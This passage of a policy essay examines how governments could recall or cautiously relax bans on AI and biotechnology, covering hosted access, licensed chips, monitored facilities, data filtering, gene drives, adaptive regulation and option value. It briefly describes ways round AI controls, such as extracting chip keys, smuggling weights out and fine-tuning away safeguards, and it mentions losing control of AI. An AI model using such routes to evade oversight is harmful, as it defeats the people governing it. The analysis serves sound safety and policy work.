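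R Street argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and that an online service has none. Customers sign up with an email address and can disguise their location, and an American could forward the answers abroad. The events of June partly support this argument. The government could not shut out foreigners while letting Americans in, but Anthropic's control of its service gave it a chokepoint for shutting out everyone. As a result, security teams in the United States and allied countries also lost the models. A host that had verified its customers' identities before the launch could have limited the recall to fewer customers.

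The government's legal power to restrict access was less secure than the company's technical power to do so. The Commerce Department has often used letters of this kind to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would reach Anthropic's foreign engineers but not its ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. To reach those customers, the department had to treat remote use of a model as an export. It had taken the opposite view of remote software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A government that wants to rely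 on hosted access should probably pass such a law before it lifts the ban, because a court could otherwise restore access to a recalled model.

Turning off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not affect anybody else's models. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did so well in AISI's hacking tests. Users also kept what they had gained from three days of access, including code the models had written and what they had learned about using them. A rival sending nearly 3 million requests a day, the peak rate Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, could have collected almost 9 million answers in that time to train its own model.

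A recall also gives customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can recall. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 by saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", Gordon reports, and some European lawmakers called the American recall power a "kill switch". It is unclear how many customers switched. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order, but the company had just released a new model. Chinese models also took the top four places that week on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but demand there had already been shifting toward them. Still, a government that recalls hosted models often, or for secret reasons, could drive users to downloadable models and lose the control it was trying to use.

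### Chips that need a renewable licence

Hosted access depends on a company that obeys the government. A government may also want some control over companies that buy their own chips, particularly companies abroad. Under one proposal, each AI chip would contain a secure component that checks for a licence, a short digital message that only the licensing authority can sign. The licence would last for a set time or number of operations, after which the chip would stop or run very slowly unless the licence was renewed. The authority could therefore withdraw permission to use a chip by not renewing its licence, as it would if the owner refused to admit inspectors.

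The length of the licence determines how much computing an owner can do after a dispute with the authority. A thousand H100s running at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in thirty days. The owner of such a cluster could use a final thirty-day licence to complete a training run larger than the MIRI draft would allow anyone. With a one-day licence, the same owner could perform only about 4 × 10^22 operations. But with such short licences, a fault at the authority could stop hospitals' and banks' computers within a day.

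Chips could also report their location. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because no signal can travel farther than that and back in a millisecond. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The check would help an enforcer find smuggled chips, such as the 140,000 that may have reached China in 2024, and the authority could then stop their use by letting their licences lapse.

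These methods have several weak points. An owner can spend months attacking a chip's secure component and, after extracting the key, could have another device answer in the chip's place. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license chips at will. Older chips may lack the necessary hardware. Foreign buyers may also refuse chips that another government can switch off. In 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20 over security worries, even though it needed no such licence.

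A lapsed licence also does not restrict models the owner has already trained. The owner can move the weights to older, unlicensed chips or publish them, as DeepSeek did with V3.

### Work confined to monitored facilities

A government can permit dangerous work only in buildings that inspectors may enter. Staff use the equipment on site, and inspectors watch what goes in and out. To recall the technology, the government locks the buildings and counts what is inside.

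Limiting who holds the smallpox virus has worked fairly well for decades. After doctors eradicated the disease, countries destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the virus. But inspectors can count only the copies they know about. In 2014, scientists clearing out a storage room on the NIH campus near Washington found six forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s.

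With AI, inspectors would mainly have to stop the weights from leaving the facility. One way is to limit how much data can be sent out each day. Suppose a facility houses a model as large as Kimi K3, whose compressed weights take up 1.4 terabytes. If the outgoing line carries at most 5 gigabytes a day, smuggling the weights out through it would take at least 280 days. Five gigabytes is more than a billion tokens of text, which should be plenty for a few research groups. But a service that sent 2,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million people would need about 800 gigabytes a day, and a limit that high would let all the weights out in under two days. A facility that serves the public therefore needs other protections against theft, such as encryption and strict control over who can access the weights.

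After a recall, the staff still know how to do the work, although the authorities know who they are. Research results are also already outside the facility, unless inspectors reviewed each one before release. Foreign inspectors cannot lock anything if the host government keeps them out, as Iran has done at its bombed enrichment sites since 2025.

### Open-weight models without the dangerous knowledge

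Because nobody can recall published weights, researchers have looked for ways to make models safer to publish. They usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or they try to remove information about a subject from it. Anyone with the weights can undo these changes with a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents on biology that might help somebody make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. Even the more elaborate filter, in which a small AI model reviewed suspicious documents, added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and no better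 than guessing on one version of the biology test. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material over 10,000 training steps, using about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given a document containing it. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood the strongest attack tested. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already find the right document may not gain much from the model. They also tried to strengthen the protection by training models on false biology, but this gave no clear benefit and often improved the models' scores on the dangerous material.

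In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. After every fifty ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text it took to retrain each model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For the largest model, it took about 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.1 million with suppression added, roughly twenty times as much. For the smallest model, suppression only tripled the amount, so the advantage may grow further with size. The largest model lost little of its general ability but did somewhat worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

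Twenty times as much text is still very little. Two million tokens is about twenty novels, and a single H100 at half speed could in principle process that for a model of this size in about half a minute. A model a thousand times larger would take about seven hours of one chip's work on the same text. The two studies' figures are not comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about risky biology, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well they predicted the wording of medical papers. Neither study shows that a determined group with good data and plenty of chips would fail, and the models tested were hundreds of times smaller than the leading open ones.

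Both methods are designed for dangers that depend on knowledge of a particular subject. They are less promising against hacking, because a model that writes and fixes software well has already learned much of what hacking requires. A filter strong enough to remove the ability to hack would probably ruin the model for programmers.

If a developer discovers after publication that the filter missed something, the copies already downloaded will keep the flaw. Filtering can be more useful for recall when the model stays on the host's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connect it to the model only for trusted users. In an emergency, the host could disconnect the database without interrupting everyone else's use of the model.

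### Gene drives designed to fade out

Biologists have proposed a type of gene drive that would disappear from the wild on its own. A *gene drive* is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring. It cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. A drive can therefore spread a trait through a wild population, for example one that makes mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. A standard drive may keep spreading to every connected population, including those in countries that never agreed to it, so even a field trial could be irreversible.

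A *daisy-chain drive* divides the machinery into several parts on different chromosomes. In a three-part version, part A carries the desired trait, part B makes A spread, and part C makes B spread. Nothing makes C spread, so natural selection gradually removes it from the population. Without C, B stops spreading and disappears, and then A does too.

Noble, Min and colleagues (2019), in *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, modelled five equal populations in a row, with neighbours exchanging about 1% of their members each generation. They simulated releasing modified organisms into the first population. The trait from a daisy-chain drive reached nearly all of the first population, about 80% of the second and about 20% of the third, and was negligible in the last two. A standard drive took over all five.

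Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Daisy-chain gene drives*, found less spillover in a model of two populations. Their daisy-chain drive peaked at 94% in the target population and 11% in the neighboring one, compared with about 99% in both for a standard drive. They assumed that the helper parts did more harm to the organisms carrying them and that wild organisms kept arriving from outside, which both limit spread. The daisy-chain release also had to be a hundred times larger. But Dhole, Vella and colleagues (2018), in *Invasion and migration of spatially self‐limiting gene drives*, found that daisy-chain drives needed the smallest release of the three self-limiting designs they compared.

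The case for daisy-chain drives rests almost entirely on models. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, a 2020 document from the European Food Safety Authority, called them theoretical. Verkuijl and colleagues found that the drives depend heavily on efficient cutting and copying. If these work poorly, the parts become separated and the trait may never spread far enough to be useful. More dangerously, a piece of one part could move into another and close the chain into a loop, producing a drive that sustains itself. Noble and colleagues tested altered genetic sequences in human cells to make such accidents less likely, but wrote that researchers still had to study whether the resulting drives would be stable in large animal populations.

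The trait might also outlast the drive. In one of Noble and colleagues' models, it could remain indefinitely if the mutations that would replace it harmed the organism even more, though they expected the arrival of wild organisms to prevent this in practice. They also warned that a daisy-chain drive cannot by itself keep modified genes from crossing a border. *Modelling daisy quorum drive* (de Haas, Kläy and colleagues, 2024) models a later design that would spread easily at first but later only where it was already common, which should limit spillover into neighbouring populations.

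People who change their minds about a daisy-chain drive can't make it fade immediately. Some other designs give them more control. *Split versions of Cleave and Rescue selfish genetic elements* describes drives that lose their power to spread at a predictable rate unless people reinforce them with regular releases. Authorities would end the permission by stopping the releases, much as they would end a chip licence by not renewing it. An expiry date wouldn't work for a published AI model, because anyone who has the weights can run them with software that ignores it.

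### What survives a recall

The table ranks these means by what would remain in circulation after a successful recall, from the least to the most.

| Means | What the recall stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-limiting gene drive, if it works as modelled | The trait's spread, after some generations | Nothing in the wild, apart from any ecological damage |
| Hosted access | New answers | Outputs, including any that rivals have used for training |
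| Monitored facility | Work at the site | The staff's know-how, and any results already released |
| Licensed chips | Further computation on those chips | Working copies of models already trained |
| Open-weight model without dangerous knowledge | Nothing | Working copies, which somebody may retrain |

The order in the middle of this ranking depends on how many people are involved and how skilled they are. Hosted access ranks above a monitored facility because customers learn to use a model, while the facility's staff learn to build one. But fifty engineers whose names the government knows may be easier to deal with than a hundred million customers who have saved the model's answers. Hosted access would fall to the bottom of the ranking if somebody stole the weights.

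A government can also combine several of these methods. For example, a developer could train a model on licensed chips in a monitored facility and offer it to the public only as a hosted service. After a recall, customers would still have their saved outputs and engineers would still have their know-how, but outsiders would have no working copy unless someone had stolen one or trained a substitute.

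## How large and how fast each step should be

The more a government permits, the more stays behind if it later withdraws the permission. It can limit this by taking a small step and waiting to see what happens before taking another. But while it waits, people go without any benefits the technology would have brought. The government therefore needs a way to decide how large each step should be and how long to wait between steps.

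### A cap that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this choice using a model of a firm that decides in each period whether to raise a technology's level. The level, which might stand for the size of AI models or for how widely people use them, can never fall. A regulator can tax the firm or forbid it to pass a certain level. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows whether the technology is good or bad. A higher level increases society's gain if the technology is good and its loss if it is bad.

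The firm and the regulator learn by doing, which means raising the level, as when a developer trains a larger model and finds out what it can do. They also learn by waiting at a given level, as when a drug's side effect appears only after several years. Raising the level is risky because nobody can undo it if the news is bad, but waiting delays the benefits if the news is good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows, and forbids the firm from going above that path. Below it, the firm pays no tax and may move as it likes. Each period's cap depends on what the regulator has learned by then, so it might rise a long way after good news or stay where it is for years after bad news.

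They prove two theorems about this rule. The first applies to a regulator who does not know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. It assumes that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to go ahead, because it bears only part of the harm or takes an outsized share of the gains. Under these assumptions, no other scheme of taxes and limits gives society a better result in the worst case across what the firm might learn and how eager it might be.

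The rule works because the firm cares less about the harm than the regulator does, and so is more eager to proceed. If the firm stops short of the cap, it does so because of something it knows or expects to learn, and the regulator would want to stop too. The regulator can therefore leave the firm alone below the cap. A firm that wants to go above the cap may have good news or may care too little about the danger, and the regulator cannot tell which. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can do no better than its own preferred path. In every other case, the cap does at least as well for the regulator as that path would.

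The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to the rule. A government may announce a regulation that looks good and later have a reason to change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best worst-case result. A rule that kept the same cap but rewarded the firm for moving up to it would not be time-consistent. The reward would tempt the firm to go on when its own findings gave it reason to stop, so the regulator would later want to withdraw the reward.

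Neither theorem implies that the steps should be small. If the regulator were already confident and expected to learn little by waiting, its preferred path could be one large jump. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, they also thought that AI might still be some way from needing limits. The case for a slower path is stronger if people can use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo's results still hold then, provided the harm gets no easier to prevent as the level rises.

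### How long to wait for bad news

In the main model of Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), people learn only by doing. The best rule in that model combines a fixed fee for developing the technology at all with a hard quota on how far the firm may go. The quota protects against "weak optimism". Suppose a firm will continue if it is 80% sure that the technology is safe, while the regulator would want to be 95% sure. A dangerous technology may do no visible harm for a long time before it causes a catastrophe. During that time, the firm's confidence might rise to 85% and then 90%, and the firm would keep going while still short of the regulator's 95%. Without a rule, the regulator's expected loss has no upper limit in some of the paper's examples.

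When the regulator also learns, the quota should rise or fall with the regulator's own beliefs, not with the firm's growing confidence. A regulator that relies on developers to interpret the evidence cannot really use this rule, so it needs its own experts.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) quantify the wait in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector decides when to adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

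The paper's illustrative example starts with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after twenty years on average. Half of the adopting sectors would be stuck with the technology, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. After twenty years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls to about 8%, and after forty to about 3%. The best plan starts slowly and then speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

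In the model, a better technology spreads more slowly because it also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a delay of a few decades sacrifices little of its benefits if they will keep growing for centuries. With the numbers above, the formula has the first sector adopting after about 18 years in the slower-growing case and about 9 in the faster one, so the better technology starts sooner but finishes later.

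The order of adoption matters as well as the speed. Without regulation, firms adopt too early because they do not bear all the harm, and the most harmful uses may come first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax would slow adoption without changing its order. A regulator can change the order by allowing the less dangerous uses now and forbidding the others until later.

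These long delays depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this for AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his research, explains that some harms, such as the replacement of workers, are hard to assess without real deployment. Slowing down would then only delay learning about them. The argument is weaker if deployment is irreversible, since people might discover the harm too late to do anything about it. Gans (2024) therefore calls for ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

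If a harm will only show up once a technology is in use, a government learns nothing about it by extending the ban, and a small, closely controlled trial is more useful. If the harm takes time to appear, the wait between steps has to be at least that long. For example, if a new kind of fraud took nine months to show up in police figures and the government raised the limit every six months, it would take its second step before seeing the results of the first.

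### Leaks, rivals and sudden jumps in harm

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's two models, the technology advances only when a firm decides to raise its level, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's, it spreads only when a sector decides to adopt it. A leak can bypass both decisions. A regulator might allow only three laboratories to train a more capable model, but if someone steals the weights and posts them, everyone has that model at once. A cautious regulator would therefore judge the size of a step by what a leak would put into circulation, even if it had licensed only a few people.

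The models also leave out rival countries. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a deadline to represent one. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, has proposed capping the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example at 1% a month. It estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival could catch up in about a year. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk near that cap and to delay no milestone by more than a year.

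In Gan's scenario, developers at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research proved less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule could keep the danger under the ceiling and still finish within 30 months.

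Gan separates the danger of having a model in the world, which accumulates each month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which comes with each advance. Going slowly does not reduce the second danger, and it prolongs exposure to existing models, so a slow schedule is safer only if people use the time to make the models safer.

One possible way to keep both promises is for the developer to put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow the original full-speed schedule at a later date, rather than take a series of small steps. Because its computing power keeps growing, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it to keep to that schedule, instead of half, and can use the difference for more safety research. If safety research is only just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. An 8%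 chance of permanently losing control of AI would still be an extraordinary risk to accept. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

Small steps may also give no warning if the harm arrives suddenly. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model assumes that harm changes smoothly with the level of the technology. Suppose instead that AI models are of no use to someone building a biological weapon until they reach a certain capability, and then become very useful. Ten steps below that point would be uneventful and reassuring, but the eleventh could be a disaster. Going slowly then helps only if tests at one level can predict what will happen at the next.

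### Recombinant DNA, a relaxation in stages

Biologists have relaxed a ban in stages at least once, with good results. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, making *recombinant DNA*, which they often grew in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The voluntary moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

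The scientists at Asilomar had very little evidence to go on. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, points out that the answers would eventually have to come from the very experiments they thought might be hazardous. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, promoted starting anyway with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, the participants agreed that most work should resume with safeguards and that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day, an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

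The NIH's full guidelines, issued in June 1976, matched the precautions for each experiment to its estimated danger and banned a few experiments. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which required little more than good ordinary practice, to P4, which required airlocks and sealed cabinets. *DNA Tumour Viruses and the Fabulous Fifth Floor*, a history of one laboratory, describes a P3 room where researchers in protective suits worked under negative pressure, so that air would leak in and not out. Riskier experiments also required weakened host bacteria. One such strain, χ1776, depended on nutrients scarce in the human gut, and bile killed it.

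Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH then led a test designed to make the feared accident as likely as possible. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in hamsters. Working in a P4 laboratory, their team put the virus's complete DNA into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and checked whether the mice became infected. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. Some injected preparations containing two copies joined end to end caused infections, but far less readily than the virus itself.

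The team also needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was without bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, found in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979) that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the virus at infecting mice. Mice that ate the DNA did not become infected. Putting a virus's genes into laboratory bacteria therefore seemed to make them less dangerous than in nature, at least for this virus in mice.

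In 1977, scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. According to Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, nobody substantially relaxed the Asilomar agreements until the end of 1978. The polyoma papers appeared in March 1979, too late to prompt this first loosening, though officials may have known the results earlier. Further revisions in the early 1980s exempted most routine experiments.

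This is a good example of learning by doing at low risk, but several things made it easier than relaxing an AI ban would be. The weakened bacteria would probably have died if they had escaped, whereas a stolen AI model works as well outside the laboratory as inside. Rowe and Martin could also test the feared outcome on mice, while nobody has an equally safe way to test whether an AI system would take power from people if it could. And the NIH paid for much of the research, so it could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw funding.

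The fears about recombinant DNA also turned out to be largely unfounded, so officials only had to loosen the rules at a sensible pace. If an experiment in 1980 had shown a serious danger, they would have had to reimpose the rules on a young biotechnology industry with investors and products, and nobody knows how well that would have worked.

### Writing the steps into law

The obvious way to loosen a ban based on a compute threshold is to raise the threshold a little at a time. These steps can be larger than they look. If a treaty triples its limit every year, the limit is 243 times as high after five years. If researchers also remain free to improve their methods, and the methods become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the new limit achieves what would originally have taken about 59,000 times as much compute as the old limit allowed.

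Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what should trigger each increase. Finke looked for guidance in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

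None of the triggers that Finke compares is satisfactory. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger. It also lets developers prepare and lobbyists time their pressure. A period without AI accidents is only weak evidence of safety, because the systems in use during the ban would be less capable than those it forbids. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an accident on purpose. A requirement for real progress in safety would address the danger most directly, but experts have not agreed on how much progress is enough.

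Finke therefore recommends starting with a five-year agreement that imposes limits immediately and creates an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members cannot agree on those conditions in time, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, a member could leave before it was finished.

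This plan has a serious weakness if lifting the ban is irreversible. If the members agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, the limits apparently lapse after five years, even if no one has shown that lifting them is safe. Any member that wants the limits gone would have a reason to block agreement.

The history of expiring bans suggests this danger is real. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004 when its supporters could not get it renewed, and Congress had not restored it twenty years later. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The two countries used it, but Russia suspended its participation before the extra time ran out, and the treaty has now expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum term of about 14 years, after which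 one country's notice could end it for everyone, and Japan gave that notice.

A safer design puts the expiry date on the permission instead of the ban. A government might let a laboratory train models up to a higher limit for two years, after which the old limit would apply again unless officials renewed the licence, so a deadlock would restore the ban. Letting the licence expire would not recall models that the laboratory had already released, so the design works best with hosted access or other arrangements that the government can withdraw.

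Lawmakers can also make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it. For example, American law on the efficiency of household appliances lets the Department of Energy make a standard stricter but forbids it to weaken one it has already issued. When the department tried to replace a strict standard for air conditioners with a milder one, a federal appeals court stopped it in 2004. Such a rule binds officials but not the legislature, which can still change the law.

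The treaty on the MIRI book's companion website apparently lets a simple majority raise the limits. It could instead require two-thirds for any increase and keep a simple majority for reductions. Its thirty-day emergency power could apply only to reductions. The thirty-day limit would also prevent a single false alarm from leading to a stricter ban that opponents would need two-thirds of the votes to undo.

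### Whether users and investors would block a reversal

All these rules assume that a government will still be willing to tighten a limit when the evidence warrants it. Critics can object that each step creates customers, employees and investors who have a reason to resist tighter limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem does not resolve this objection. Their regulator keeps to the rule because it always wants what is best for society, but a real regulator answers to politicians, and some of their voters and donors will by then depend on the technology.

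Evidence from permissions with expiry dates is mixed. The US Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981. Companies came to rely on it, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. A tax credit carries no irreversible risk, but the case shows that an expiry date can have little effect once enough firms benefit.

The European Union's pesticide rules are a closer comparison, because they license products that may turn out to be harmful. The EU approves each active ingredient for no more than fifteen years at a time. In January 2020 it refused to renew its approval of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that may harm children's brain development, and farmers had to stop using it within months. The EU has so far extended its approval of glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, at every deadline. It renewed the approval for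 five years in 2017, then added a year because the safety review was late. In 2023 its member countries could not reach the required majority either for or against another renewal, and the European Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

Experts disagreed more about how dangerous glyphosate was than about chlorpyrifos, which explains part of the difference. Glyphosate also had many more users, and EU law let its approval continue while the review was unfinished and gave the Commission the final decision after a deadlock. An expiry clause on an AI licence would need to end the permission if the review is late or the vote is deadlocked.

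American AI policy gives the critics some support. After Nvidia lobbied against the April 2025 restriction on its H20 chip, the government agreed within about three months to allow sales again. By contrast, the few makers of ghost gun kits had no large group of customers to defend them and could not save their business. Resistance seems to grow when more people depend on a product and when it is harder to replace.

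That is a reason to limit the number of users as well as the technology's capability in the first steps, at least until the government has seen what the technology does. Short licences help too, since investors will put less money into a business that may have to close in two years. But short licences also make the trial less informative. A company that expects to lose its licence may never build the products whose effects the government wanted to observe, and a hospital is unlikely to reorganise its work around a system it may soon have to give up.

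## How much more evidence an irreversible step requires

Short licences and small trials suit steps that a government can reverse. Other steps, such as publishing the weights of a capable AI model or letting thousands of people learn a banned method, are likely to be final however carefully officials prepare them. Before taking one of these, a government has to decide how sure it needs to be that the technology is safe.

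### The cost of being wrong

Scientists never prove a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this the problem of *inductive risk*. On Rudner's view, accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that level of confidence was enough.

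Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. He answered that a scientist who reports a 5% probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which takes another judgement about the evidence. This answer is not very convincing, since people can give a rough estimate without treating it as established. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics of the argument but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

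The prohibition proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would end once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely. Two scientists who both put the chance of disaster at 5% could disagree about whether that counts as safe, and a survey of their opinions would not show why. A legislature can avoid some of this confusion by asking experts for probabilities and setting the acceptable level of risk itself, in public and before the results arrive. It can also set different levels for different steps, since evidence that is good enough for a hosted service may be far too weak for publishing the same model's weights.

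### The value of keeping the choice open

Rudner's examples involve a single decision, but a government can postpone its decision and learn more. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that being able to postpone has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis tends to miss. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

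Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using wild land as an example. The owner can develop or preserve the land in each of two periods, but development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns which use is better from then on.

An owner who has preserved the land can wait for news about the benefits of each use and then choose whichever has turned out best. An owner who has already developed it gets the same news but cannot act on it. The average benefit from waiting is at least as high as the benefit expected from choosing the use that looks best on average today, and the difference is the *option value* of preserving the land. Comparing only the average future benefit of each use leaves this value out. The option value is zero if no possible news would change the owner's choice. It does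 not depend on a dislike of risk, so it applies even to a government that is indifferent to risk.

Option value is never negative, but waiting can still be a mistake. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accused another economist of confusing the value of the option with the case for waiting. If waiting would lose large enough benefits in the first period, a landowner should develop the land at once, even though this gives up the option. They also warned against adding option value as a separate benefit, because an analysis that allows for later decisions already includes it.

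Irreversibility can substantially raise the threshold for acting, even in ordinary business. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should delay an irreversible investment until the expected benefits are twice the cost. A firm can usually lose no more than it has invested, whereas a government that lifts a ban may cause losses far larger than anything it spent.

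### When the prospect of learning favours acting now

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, tested whether someone who expects better information should keep more options open by comparing people who have the same beliefs today but expect different amounts of news before their next decision. If the choice is all-or-nothing and final, the prospect of more news can only favour waiting. Similarly, a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways should pave less now if they expect to learn more.

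The prospect of learning more does not always lead people to save more. Suppose a person divides their wealth among three periods and will learn more about the return on their savings before the second. They can't get back money they spend now, so the prospect of news seems to be a reason to spend less. But the news will also let them manage the rest of their money better, which leaves them better off on average and able to afford more spending now. In Epstein's model, which effect is larger depends on their *relative risk aversion*, a measure of how strongly they dislike gambling with a share of their wealth. The prospect of news makes them save more if this measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

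The effect can be small. Suppose savings carried into the third period are equally likely to quadruple or to lose three-quarters of their value, with no other interest or discounting. The prospect of learning the return in advance then raises first-period saving from 71.9% to 73.8% of wealth if risk aversion is 0.5, but lowers it from 71.1% to 70.3% if risk aversion is 2.

Economists disagree about how much Epstein's exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that later researchers overstated their importance. Epstein's condition guarantees a particular result, but the result can also hold when the condition fails. They consider the genuine exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the ordinary result holds widely, but that it fails when people,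 such as the saver with a risk aversion of 2, are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

Fully repealing a ban is an all-or-nothing choice, so the prospect of learning more favours waiting. Exceptions to this could matter more when a ban is only partly relaxed. For example, a government might expect to learn within a year which vaccine works best against a family of viruses. Since it could then respond better to an accident, it might reasonably allow somewhat more research on those viruses now.

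### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A government can lift a ban now or wait one period, such as a year. Permitting the technology brings a benefit B per period if it is safe and causes a loss L per period if it is unsafe. The government puts the probability that the technology is unsafe at p. It learns the truth after one period, and T more periods follow. If it has lifted the ban and the technology proves unsafe, an attempt to restore the ban succeeds with probability r and otherwise fails permanently.

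Suppose the government learns the truth even if it waits. Waiting then costs it one period's benefit if the technology is safe, or (1−p)B on average. Lifting the ban now exposes it to a loss in the first period and, if the re-ban fails, in all T periods that follow. The average loss is pL[1+T(1−r)]. The government should therefore lift the ban now only if

p/(1−p) < B/(L[1+T(1−r)])

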